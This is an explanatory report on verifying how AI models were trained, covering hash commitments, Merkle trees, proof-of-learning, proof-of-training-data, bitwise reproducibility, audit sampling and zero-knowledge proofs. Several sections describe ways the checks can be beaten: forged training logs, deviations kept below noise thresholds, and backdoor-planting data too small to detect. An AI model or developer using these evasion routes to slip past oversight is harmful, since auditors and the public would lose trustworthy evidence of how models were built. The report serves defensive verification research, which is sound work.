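# Binding AI Training Runs with Attested Hardware and Verifiable Commitments

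## What would it mean to bind a training run?

An AI model such as a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. A developer produces the weights through training, in which software repeatedly runs the model on a large amount of data, measures how far its output falls short of an objective, and adjusts the weights slightly. The data, the objective and any late corrections therefore determine much of what the finished model does, and developers make public statements about all of them. Someone who has only the finished weights cannot tell from them whether those statements are true, and nothing technical stops the developer from breaking its promises on the next run.

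Binding a training run means removing some of that freedom. The developer fixes parts of the run in advance, in a way that lets others check them afterwards or makes them hard to depart from. The wider research field is called verification, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. The prover makes such a claim, and the verifier checks it. Researchers have proposed verifying training by re-running parts of it, by cryptographic proof, and by attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded.

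### From raw text to a released model

Frontier developers usually describe their training in general terms. According to the few paragraphs on training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was trained on a proprietary mix of web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, then trained further towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in much more detail the training of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team released the data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints, each a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training.

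The largest of the six has about 375 billion weights. In pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing power, it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A middle stage continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including much longer documents.

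The team then moved to post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. It trained five versions of the model by reinforcement learning, each for a different domain, such as search or tool use. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores the outcomes, and each update makes successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the five versions by combining their weights, tested the result, and used fine-tuning, which here means training on demonstrations of good answers, to fix the weaknesses it found. Other developers use a different order. The makers of Evon, a model for Indian languages described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), fine-tuned before applying reinforcement learning.

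Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and act on stated values. It need not be a separate stage. Microsoft AI (2026) combined safety and helpfulness training in the reinforcement learning of its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Developers often add another step at release by publishing compressed copies of the model for cheaper hardware. The numbers in a compressed copy differ from those in the original, and the K2 Team published 23 such copies.

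| Stage | Data | Objective | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text and its order can be fixed beforehand | Next-token prediction, a short piece of code | Starting weights beforehand, checkpoints as they appear |
| Fine-tuning | The demonstrations | Imitating the demonstrations | Checkpoints before and after |
| Reinforcement learning | The tasks, though not the model's attempts at them, which do not exist yet | The grading program, including any model that does the grading | Each version before merging, and the merged model |
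| Safety training | Test prompts and the written policy | The grader's instructions | Checkpoints before and after, if the stage is separate |
| Release | None | None | The final weights and every compressed copy |

The weights column differs from the others because nobody can fix in advance what training will produce. A developer can only record checkpoints as they come and link each one to the one before. A promise that covered only data and objectives would leave out the merging step, which took the K2 Team a few minutes and changed the entire model without using any data or objective.

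Real runs also change along the way. The K2 Team switched to an updated data mix partway through pre-training its largest model and used test results to shape later stages. When a mathematics recipe destabilised its smallest model, the team alternated mathematics with coding. Evon's developers discarded a stretch of fine-tuning after finding an error in how they had split the data, rebuilt the curriculum, and later restarted from an earlier checkpoint because subsequent ones showed signs of trouble. No developer could keep a promise that ruled out ordinary repairs like these, but allowing them means that someone could pass off an improper change as a repair.

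### Why a published recipe is not enough

Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* why publishing everything about a training run would not prove how the model was trained. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and Mithril Security, a start-up working on secure hardware. Their main point is that weights are generally not reproducible. Two runs with identical code and data can produce different weights, and repeating a large run would be very expensive even if the weights always matched. An outsider therefore cannot confirm a published recipe by following it and comparing results, and could not tell if the developer had published a false or partial training set.

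Aguirre and Millet note that competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work give even well-meaning developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product. They also note that, after training, a provider can deploy a different model from the one an auditor certified.

Their argument also applies to the most open releases. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a family of Swiss models whose makers published every training dataset, an auditable list of them, and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Readers can inspect all of this but must still trust that this data, and nothing else, produced those weights. Such a release does at least give a sceptic something to re-run, unlike the few paragraphs in a typical system card.

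On this account, a certified record of each training step would close the gap. This record, called a training transcript, covers data, settings and checkpoints, and a trusted system or third party certifies it. Aguirre and Millet built a small demonstration using a security chip found in most servers. They acknowledge that it covered only fine-tuning, used publicly available data and ran on one company's cloud. They also note that no third party had audited it and that its robustness was untested.

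They also wrote in July 2024 that developers had no technical means of proving how they had trained a model. That claim now needs qualifying, because Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, certify training runs for language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their method slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 in their reference run, which used a model at the top of that range. The largest K2-Horizon model is nearly 190 times bigger than that model.

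### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

Nearly every proposal for a trustworthy transcript starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for the common standard SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Publishing a file's hash lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed.

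A commitment adds secrecy. The developer takes the data *x*, joins a random number *r* to it, and publishes

*c* = H(*x*, *r*)

where H is the hash function. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on how to value training data, sets out the two properties this gives. The random number makes the commitment hiding: without it, an outsider who guessed the contents could confirm the guess by hashing it. The difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash makes it binding, because the developer cannot later produce a different *x* that fits. To open the commitment, the developer reveals *x* and *r*, and anyone can redo the calculation.

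With a single hash of the whole dataset, though, a developer would have to hand over everything to prove that one document was in it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the developer splits its dataset into 1,048,576 (2²⁰) shards. (The 21.6 terabytes of training data released with K2-Horizon would make shards of about 21 megabytes.) The developer hashes every shard, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. Each further round halves the number again, so after 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. The developer publishes it before training starts.

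Suppose a verifier wants to check whether a particular shard belongs to the dataset. The prover sends the shard and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The first is the hash that was paired with the shard's own hash, the second is the hash that was paired with their combined hash, and so on up the tree. The verifier hashes the shard, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the published root, the shard was in the dataset. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and doubling the number of shards would add only one more hash.

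Developers can also commit to a model's weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model wrote a given reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to a model with 400 billion weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and produces a 6.5-megabyte commitment. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) recommends a simpler measure, in which publishers sign the models they upload so that users can detect a swapped or altered file. Such a signature protects the model after release but contains no information about its training.

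*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that hashes match only when texts are identical, so two passages with the same meaning but slightly different wording have entirely different hashes. A developer that promised to exclude a document could train on a light paraphrase of it, and comparing hashes would not reveal this.

The larger limitation is that a commitment identifies a file but does not show whether the developer trained on it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* first states that its system establishes the integrity of records and does not prove that the training was carried out correctly, but it then says that the Merkle root binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used". That holds only if the trainer used the dataset it committed to. A developer can publish the root of one dataset and train on another without the Merkle tree exposing the switch, so a separate mechanism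 has to connect the commitment to the computation.

### Three promises and two strengths

The promises a developer might want to bind differ in how well they suit these tools.

A promise about the data mix is best suited to binding, since the data are files and most of them exist before training begins. The promise means both that the listed data went in and that nothing else did. Liu and Sharma therefore let a verifier check whether a given sample was used in training and also whether it was absent. The second check is aimed at a trainer who falsely claims to have held something back. A Merkle root alone only helps show what the declared dataset contained.

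A promise about the objective is easy to make precise for pre-training, where the objective is a short piece of code. In reinforcement learning, the objective is spread over grading programs, simulated users and sometimes other models acting as judges. The developer can hash all of these, as well as a written constitution, but hashing a constitution fixes its wording without determining how a judge applies it to a particular answer.

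The third promise is that the model went through a stated safety stage. The order of training matters as much as its content, because later training can undo earlier training. It also matters which version of the model the promise covers. Anthropic mentions that a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, without any safeguards, exists alongside the version it releases. Proof that safety training took place during the run would be of little use to a user who could not tell which version they were using. Where a developer blends safety into its general reinforcement learning, as Microsoft did, there is no separate safety stage, so the promise is about the training objective instead.

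Binding also comes in two strengths. In a tamper-evident run, a deviation leaves a trace that someone can find, while in a tamper-resistant run, something blocks the deviation or makes it harder. Commitments alone can make a run tamper-evident at most, and only if someone checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* covers both strengths, describing future chips through which any property of a computation could be "attested to, or even enforced". The board found no consensus on whether such hardware could work between rival states. Expert estimates ranged from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

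The choice between evidence and enforcement is partly political. Evidence of a deviation is useful only where someone has the power and the will to act on it. Enforcement does not depend on someone acting afterward, but it leaves much less room for the legitimate repairs that every long run seems to need.

### Who might press for a deviation

An improper demand here means an unlawful or illegitimate instruction to change a model, or one that contradicts the developer's published commitments. People disagree about who may judge whether a demand is improper. Such a demand could come from a government, the developer's owners or executives, a lone insider with access to the training systems, or an intruder who has broken into them.

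The developer and the verifier want the same thing when the threat is a lone insider or an intruder. The developer controls the machines, the keys and the logs, and can require a second person to approve any change. Binding is then a form of internal security, which developers have their own reasons to pay for. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists internal security among the uses of its work.

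Governments and owners are harder to guard against because they act through the developer. An executive can tell the staff who run the checks to skip them, or to publish a new commitment and start again. A government can pressure the whole company, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. In these cases a safeguard has to constrain the developer itself, so one that relies on the developer's cooperation fails when it is needed.

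Some technical work does assume a malicious trainer. Liu and Sharma give the trainer user-level control of the training script, data, memory and storage, and allow it to collude with the software that produces the proof. But their attacker is a researcher who wants a valid certificate for a run that does not deserve one. A government that has ordered a model retrained may not want a certificate. It can use the uncertified model openly, and the protection then depends on other people noticing that the certificate is missing and caring.

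### Has any developer done it?

A brief search of the web, the news and research preprints in early December 2026 found no frontier developer that had publicly bound the data, objective or safety stage of a production training run. Such a search can miss things, but people working in the field describe a similar picture. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists assurance of training processes as a direction for future research. Reuel and colleagues had earlier listed the verification of training data and proof of learning, meaning proof that a model results from a particular course of training, as open problems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more hopeful, and said the provenance of training data can be verified now or in the near future.

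Developers have gone further on related problems. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a live evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that was designed to keep the model's weights secret from the evaluators and the test questions secret from Google. FlashProve applies to inference, the running of a finished model, and could help a developer show that the model answering users is one the developer committed to earlier. Neither the evaluation nor FlashProve shows how the model was trained.

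The emphasis on inference is partly deliberate. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in checking inference first, to police a pause on training, and warns against relying on it alone. Lui considers checking training arguably more demanding, but says it would let some training continue under agreed limits. The computation that proofs require helps explain the preference for inference. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times that of ordinary inference on the same model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is substantially harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, carries state from step to step, and is orders of magnitude more complex.

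## Can re-running parts of a training run prove how a model was made?

The most direct way to connect a commitment to a computation is to repeat the computation. A verifier could rerun the training from the developer's transcript and check whether it produces the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. Even then, the rerun would produce the mismatch that Aguirre and Millet described, because the hardware introduces small errors. Researchers have therefore designed schemes in which the verifier repeats only short stretches of a run and, in most cases, accepts a near match.

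### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the scheme on which most later work builds. They designed it for two uses other than regulation: settling disputes in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, and letting a company outsource training to workers it does not trust. In both cases a cheat wants to avoid the work of training, so the scheme aims to make forging a proof take at least as much work as producing a real one.

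The prover keeps a log during training. Each training step updates the weights once, using a small batch of examples. The prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, and for every step it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the update. After training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.

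The verifier first checks the starting weights. Training from scratch starts from random weights, and a statistical test shows whether the logged weights look like a random draw. If the run started from an existing model, the prover needs a separate proof for that model. Errors build up along a chain of such proofs. If an honest proof passes 95% of the time, an honest chain of five passes only 77% of the time.

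The verifier then measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, selects the segments with the largest distances. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, so a break in the record should show up among the large ones. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the listed examples, and measures the result's distance from the next checkpoint in the log. The segment passes if that distance is below a set threshold.

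In the original experiments, Jia and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each run made 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps per pass. As a reference, the team used the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts.

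On CIFAR-10, repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001 on this scale. Repeating the whole run gave 0.955, even with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. An honest repeat was therefore almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The software's deterministic mode, which removes some of the randomness, reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The threshold must be above the error from an honest repeat and well below the distance between unrelated models, which is possible only for fairly short segments.

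Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for checking but takes more storage. Developers commonly save one checkpoint per pass anyway, and at that spacing the error was still well below that of a full repeat, so the log needs no extra storage for weights. But a verifier checking one segment per pass would then have to repeat the entire run. With a checkpoint every 12 steps, checking one segment per pass takes about 3% of the original computation, but the prover has to keep about 6,500 checkpoints instead of 200.

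### What the critics broke

Jia and colleagues conjectured that forging a log by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as training. They supported this with experiments but did not prove it. Zhang and colleagues published attacks on the scheme in 2021, and Fang and colleagues, including all seven members of Jia's team, published more in 2022. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that an adversary can use less computation than honest training to produce a log that passes the check.

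According to Choi and colleagues, the attacks exploited choices the scheme left to the prover. Jia and colleagues had assumed that starting weights that passed a randomness test were random, but the test was too loose to guarantee this. They had also assumed that the data came first and the weights were derived from them, but the log did not rule out data chosen to suit the weights.

Fang and colleagues also concluded that nobody could yet formally prove or disprove that the scheme was robust. A verifier has to tolerate some noise, but without an exact account of how noise affects training, nobody can show that a given threshold accepts every honest run and rejects every forged one.

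Researchers also dispute whether a training log can tie a model to one dataset. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced forging, in which different batches of data produce the same or nearly the same update to the weights. A log could then be numerically plausible and still name the wrong data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier could easily detect existing forging methods, because they could not match the original updates closely enough. It also found that infinitely many batches might in theory produce an identical update, and called for more research into whether anyone could find usable ones. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has removed the influence of particular data from a model, includes defences against two known forging methods. For now, the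 practical danger of forging seems to depend on how exact a match the verifier can demand.

### From proof of work to proof of data

Choi and colleagues address a harder problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier wants to know which data produced the model, perhaps because a rule forbids some data. A prover with something to hide may be willing to use more compute than the original training took, so the scheme has to prevent the prover from finding a second dataset that fits the same weights with any feasible amount of compute. It also has to detect when the declared data could not have produced the listed checkpoints.

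The prover hands over the data in the order it used them, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier can then retrain any segment and calculate a normalised reproduction error, a measure Choi and colleagues took from Fang and colleagues:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, Wᵢ is the one the prover claims to have reached, and Ŵᵢ is the one the verifier reaches. The numerator is the distance between the two end points, and the denominator is their average distance from the starting checkpoint. If both end points are about 10 from the start and 0.2 from each other, the error is about 0.02. The segment passes if the error stays below a tolerance ε with high probability, given the hardware's noise.

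Retraining is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that the verifier could apply to every segment. They found one in a side effect of training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the transcript is honest, memorisation of a segment's data should peak at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. A made-up checkpoint lacks the peak.

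A variant of the test estimates how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The verifier measures how much the model's memorisation of each example rose over the segment. By definition, about 10% of held-out examples fall in the lowest tenth of held-out scores, but far fewer of the examples the model has just trained on should. If 4% of the declared examples fall there, the prover can have skipped at most about 40% of them.

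Earlier attacks exploited the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and data order, so Choi and colleagues remove that choice. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a short random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document gives an unrelated seed and a different order, so when the prover chooses the data, it cannot know what the weights will be at any point in training. The argument that nobody could find a second dataset to fit is partly informal, and Choi and colleagues present the whole scheme as heuristic, without a security proof.

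They tested it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained the model on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. On GPT-2, memorisation peaked where expected, and a 1% sample of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints and to tell a complete segment from one in which they had left out 5% of the data. The effect was clearer in larger models. It faded towards the end of training in the smallest Pythia model but remained visible in the largest.

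Undeclared extra data were harder to find. The team added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to a single segment of the GPT-2 run. The memorisation test did not detect the additions, because a verifier cannot test examples it does not know about. But the jump between checkpoints was suspiciously large, and retraining the segment confirmed the difference.

Choi and colleagues say their methods can add as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. That figure covers only the new tests, not retraining. For a 1% sample, the verifier computes the equivalent of four losses per sampled example, and each takes about a third as much computation as training on the example, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each segment the verifier retrains adds another 5.6%.

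In exchange for this efficiency, the scheme aims to catch only deviations that affect a substantial share of the data. If the true dataset differs from the declared one in only a few data points, the paper considers it "near certain that the Verifier will fail to catch" the lie. The scheme therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off). *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection to both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, since a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

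The scheme also works better for some stages of training than others. A developer that changes its data mix partway through, as the K2 Team did, can declare each new dataset as it arrives and derive a new seed from it. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash the model's attempts before they exist. If a developer does its safety training with reinforcement learning, as Microsoft did, the scheme could not show that the safety training happened.

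### Checking each step as it happens

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) designed *Pots*, short for proof-of-training-steps, to catch small manipulations during the training run. The auditor might be a team supervisor and the trainer a member of staff, so the scheme suits cases where a lone insider is tampering with the run.

The trainer and auditor start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but freezes the model's early layers and updates only the last one or few, which saves up to 70% of the compute. The auditor then compares those layers with the trainer's. The auditor sets the threshold for an acceptable difference by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary.

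The team tested this by fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, and secretly replacing 10% to 100% of a batch with data meant to plant a backdoor. In most of the models, the distance between the two sets of weights rose visibly once 10% of the batch was replaced. Checking was at best three times as fast as training, so an auditor who checked every step would need at least about a third of the training time.

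Llama was the exception, because when the auditor checked only its last layer, the shift appeared only once half the batch was bad. Yet a batch that was 10% bad was enough to make the model wrongly refuse 56% of triggered requests on average. Checking several more layers improved detection. Seddik and colleagues report how far the distances rose but not how often an honest trainer would fail the check, which makes the scheme's reliability hard to judge. Detection also weakened when the auditor checked several steps at once, and the method requires both parties to use identical hardware.

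The smallest manipulation tested affected a tenth of a batch, so the experiments do not show whether the auditor would notice one bad example among hundreds.

### Making honest runs match exactly

All these schemes will miss a change small enough to stay under the threshold. Eliminating the noise would make the threshold unnecessary.

Much of the noise comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Training involves enormous numbers of long sums, which developers split across many graphics processors (GPUs). The order depends on how many GPUs there are, how the software divides the work and sometimes which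 part finishes first. Different makes of chip also round differently.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, while a bitwise reproducible one gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware. The deterministic mode in standard software provides only determinism, so it helps a developer repeat its own run but is of little use to an outside verifier with other machines.

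If training is bitwise reproducible, the verifier can hash the checkpoint it recomputes and compare that hash with the published one. Jia and colleagues decided against Merkle trees for weights because noise would give two honest parties different hashes. Requiring an exact match also rules out forged batches whose updates are only close to the real ones.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn achieved this for the whole pre-training run of OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. They rewrote the basic operations so that sums follow a fixed order and every chip rounds the same way. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published run.

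*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to training with 4-bit numbers, a format that saves money but is especially sensitive to the order of addition. If every intermediate total fits in the available digits, no rounding happens and the order doesn't affect the result. The paper reports that this held for 99.2% of the matrix results in one training run of an 8-billion-weight model. Its software uses little computation to check whether a fast result is guaranteed to be exact, and switches to slower exact arithmetic where the check can't confirm this or would rarely succeed.

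| Approach | What can change without affecting the result | Demonstrated on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode in standard software | Nothing; the machines and setup must stay the same | Now common in industry | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| CertiSum | The number of GPUs, the division of work, and the make of GPU (AMD or NVIDIA) | 200 steps of a model with 8 billion weights | Steps take 11.8–60.5% longer at larger input sizes |
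| OPEN-1B | The number of machines, and the type of chip (NVIDIA, Apple or an ordinary processor) | A full pre-training run with 1.6 billion weights | 5.2–6.8 times the runtime of ordinary 16-bit training |

The figures for deterministic mode come from *DASH* (2026), which also describes a faster way to run part of the computation deterministically. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. So at least one frontier developer can already repeat its own runs exactly, possibly for reasons unrelated to verification. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes bit-exact reproducibility of large models as a tractable engineering problem, and CertiSum's overhead supports that view better than OPEN-1B's does.

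Exact repetition may also make it possible to audit reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate the model's attempts at tasks with one program and compute the updates with another, and the two programs round numbers differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make them agree bit for bit, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that another team has made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. In principle, a verifier could then regenerate the attempts from the committed tasks, weights and random seed, so the developer would not have to commit to the attempts in advance. None of the audits described here has tried this.

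### How many steps would a verifier have to check?

Exact matching makes each check much stricter, but it does nothing for the steps that nobody checks. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, work out what this means for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records with hashes before it learns which steps the client will check. If a run has *N* steps, of which *b* would fail a check, and the client picks *s* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

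P = 1 − C(*N* − *b*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the client catches ten bad steps 40.85% of the time, five bad steps 22.83% of the time, and a single bad step 5% of the time.

For a single bad step, the formula reduces to *s* ÷ *N*, the share of the run that the client checks, so the client would have to check 95% of the steps to be 95% sure of finding it. Checking later steps won't reveal it either because, as Xia and colleagues note, the company can compute every later step correctly from the altered weights, and those steps will pass.

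Large deviations are much easier to catch. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of detecting fabricated segments as at least 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the fabricated share of the run and *n* is the number of segments checked. If half the run is fabricated, ten checks detect it 99.9% of the time. If 1% is fabricated, ten checks detect it about 10% of the time, and 95% confidence takes about 300. Their experiments used very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, but the formula does not depend on model size.

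A verifier could check the most suspicious steps first. Xia and colleagues rank steps by sudden changes in the reported loss and by unusually large or small updates, then sample the top-ranked steps more heavily. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. They then timed audits of a smaller model, using enough checks to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a bad step. Compared with purely random selection, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate cases but raised it by 38% in a case of skipped updates. They set the number of checks using knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real client would not have. Audits look practical for models with 7 to 14 billion weights, since the team replayed 2,100 steps exactly on models of that size, although they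 fine-tuned only a small set of added weights.

The other way to avoid the sampling limit is to check the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each replay a few steps of OPEN-1B until together they have checked the entire run. They write that the run ends in a single hash that definitively proves how the model was trained, but this is true only once someone has checked every step.

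*Verde* (2025) settles disagreements between two parties who have each carried out the same training. A referee compares their checkpoints, finds the first pair that differs, and has both parties repeat the stretch leading up to it with more closely spaced checkpoints, until a single step remains. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the parties repeat only about 1% of the run. This exposes even a tiny deviation if one of the two is honest, but it first requires a complete second run. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee uses its own hardware to replay stretches between committed checkpoints, so it faces the same choice between replaying a sample and replaying the whole run.

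Both sampling and full replay expose much of a training run to the verifier. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can inspect the data, code and weights and will keep them secret, and Xia and colleagues have the company show the auditor its checkpoints and batches. Checking a small part of a run can still expose most of the data. In the proof-of-learning example that repeated 3% of the computation, the checks would use about 99.8% of the training images, because the run passed over them 200 times. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing everything. For developers that will not do this, Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, but they leave its design to future work.

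## Can cryptography prove a training run without revealing it?

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer keep its data and weights secret from everyone, including the auditor. The developer would train in private and release a file that anyone could use to confirm that the training went as declared. In principle, cryptographers can build such a proof for any computation. The obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computation than the training itself, and frontier training runs are already among the largest computations anyone performs.

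### What the proof has to establish

The prover first publishes commitments to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights. It then has to prove that the declared training procedure, applied to the committed data and starting weights, produces the committed final weights.

The proof has to cover all three parts of every training step. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The software then updates the weights. The proof also has to show that each batch came from the committed data and that each step started from the weights the previous step produced.

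*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties it requires of a proof. Completeness means an honest prover passes. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of passing. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Succinctness means checking the proof takes much less work than running the computation. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are only succinct, which need not hide anything.

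Freivalds' algorithm, an old method for checking matrix multiplication, shows how checking can be cheaper than computing. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives the table *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The two sides agree if *C* is correct and, for a random *r*, almost certainly differ if it is wrong. Multiplying two tables, each 16,384 numbers wide, takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications. The test takes about 800 million because it only multiplies a table by a single column.

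Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. Several of the systems below check it with the sumcheck protocol. Sumcheck also relies on random tests, but it works on committed tables, so the verifier never sees the numbers. It handles only addition and multiplication, while neural networks also use functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For these functions, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct answers.

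### From a thousand weights to billions

According to Liang and colleagues, Garg and colleagues built the first practical system in 2023. It proves that a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset, which is the full statement set out above. But it works only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. When Liang and colleagues re-ran it on a model with about 1,000 weights, computing the commitments took about an hour and generating the proof took another ten minutes.

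Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) moved on to neural networks in *zkDL*, proving training steps for an image classifier with about 10 million weights, including the forward pass, backward pass and weight update. Proving the operations one by one, in reverse order, took 49 seconds per step. Once the prover has committed to each ReLU's inputs and outputs, however, it can prove the layers and steps in any order, so it can group similar operations from many steps and prove them together. Grouping 1,024 steps cut the time to 0.86 seconds per step.

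Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, also proves complete training steps. Liang and colleagues quote 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image classifier about the same size as Sun's. For a run of 78,000 steps, the length of the proof-of-learning experiments on image classifiers, proving would take about 19 hours at zkDL's speed and more than two years at Kaizen's. The networks and machines differ, so this does not show that zkDL is the better design. zkDL's verifier is also slow, taking about 0.19 seconds per step, or four hours for the whole run.

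Work on proving the training of language models has so far concentrated on LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proved LoRA steps on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than four seconds.

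Those times are for a single step on a single example. At the slowest of these speeds, proving a modest fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples would take the GPU about 29 days. If the prover had to make new commitments for every example, it would take roughly three times as long.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links LoRA steps into a proof of a complete fine-tuning run starting from a public model. Proving each step takes a reported 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The system folds the step proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds.

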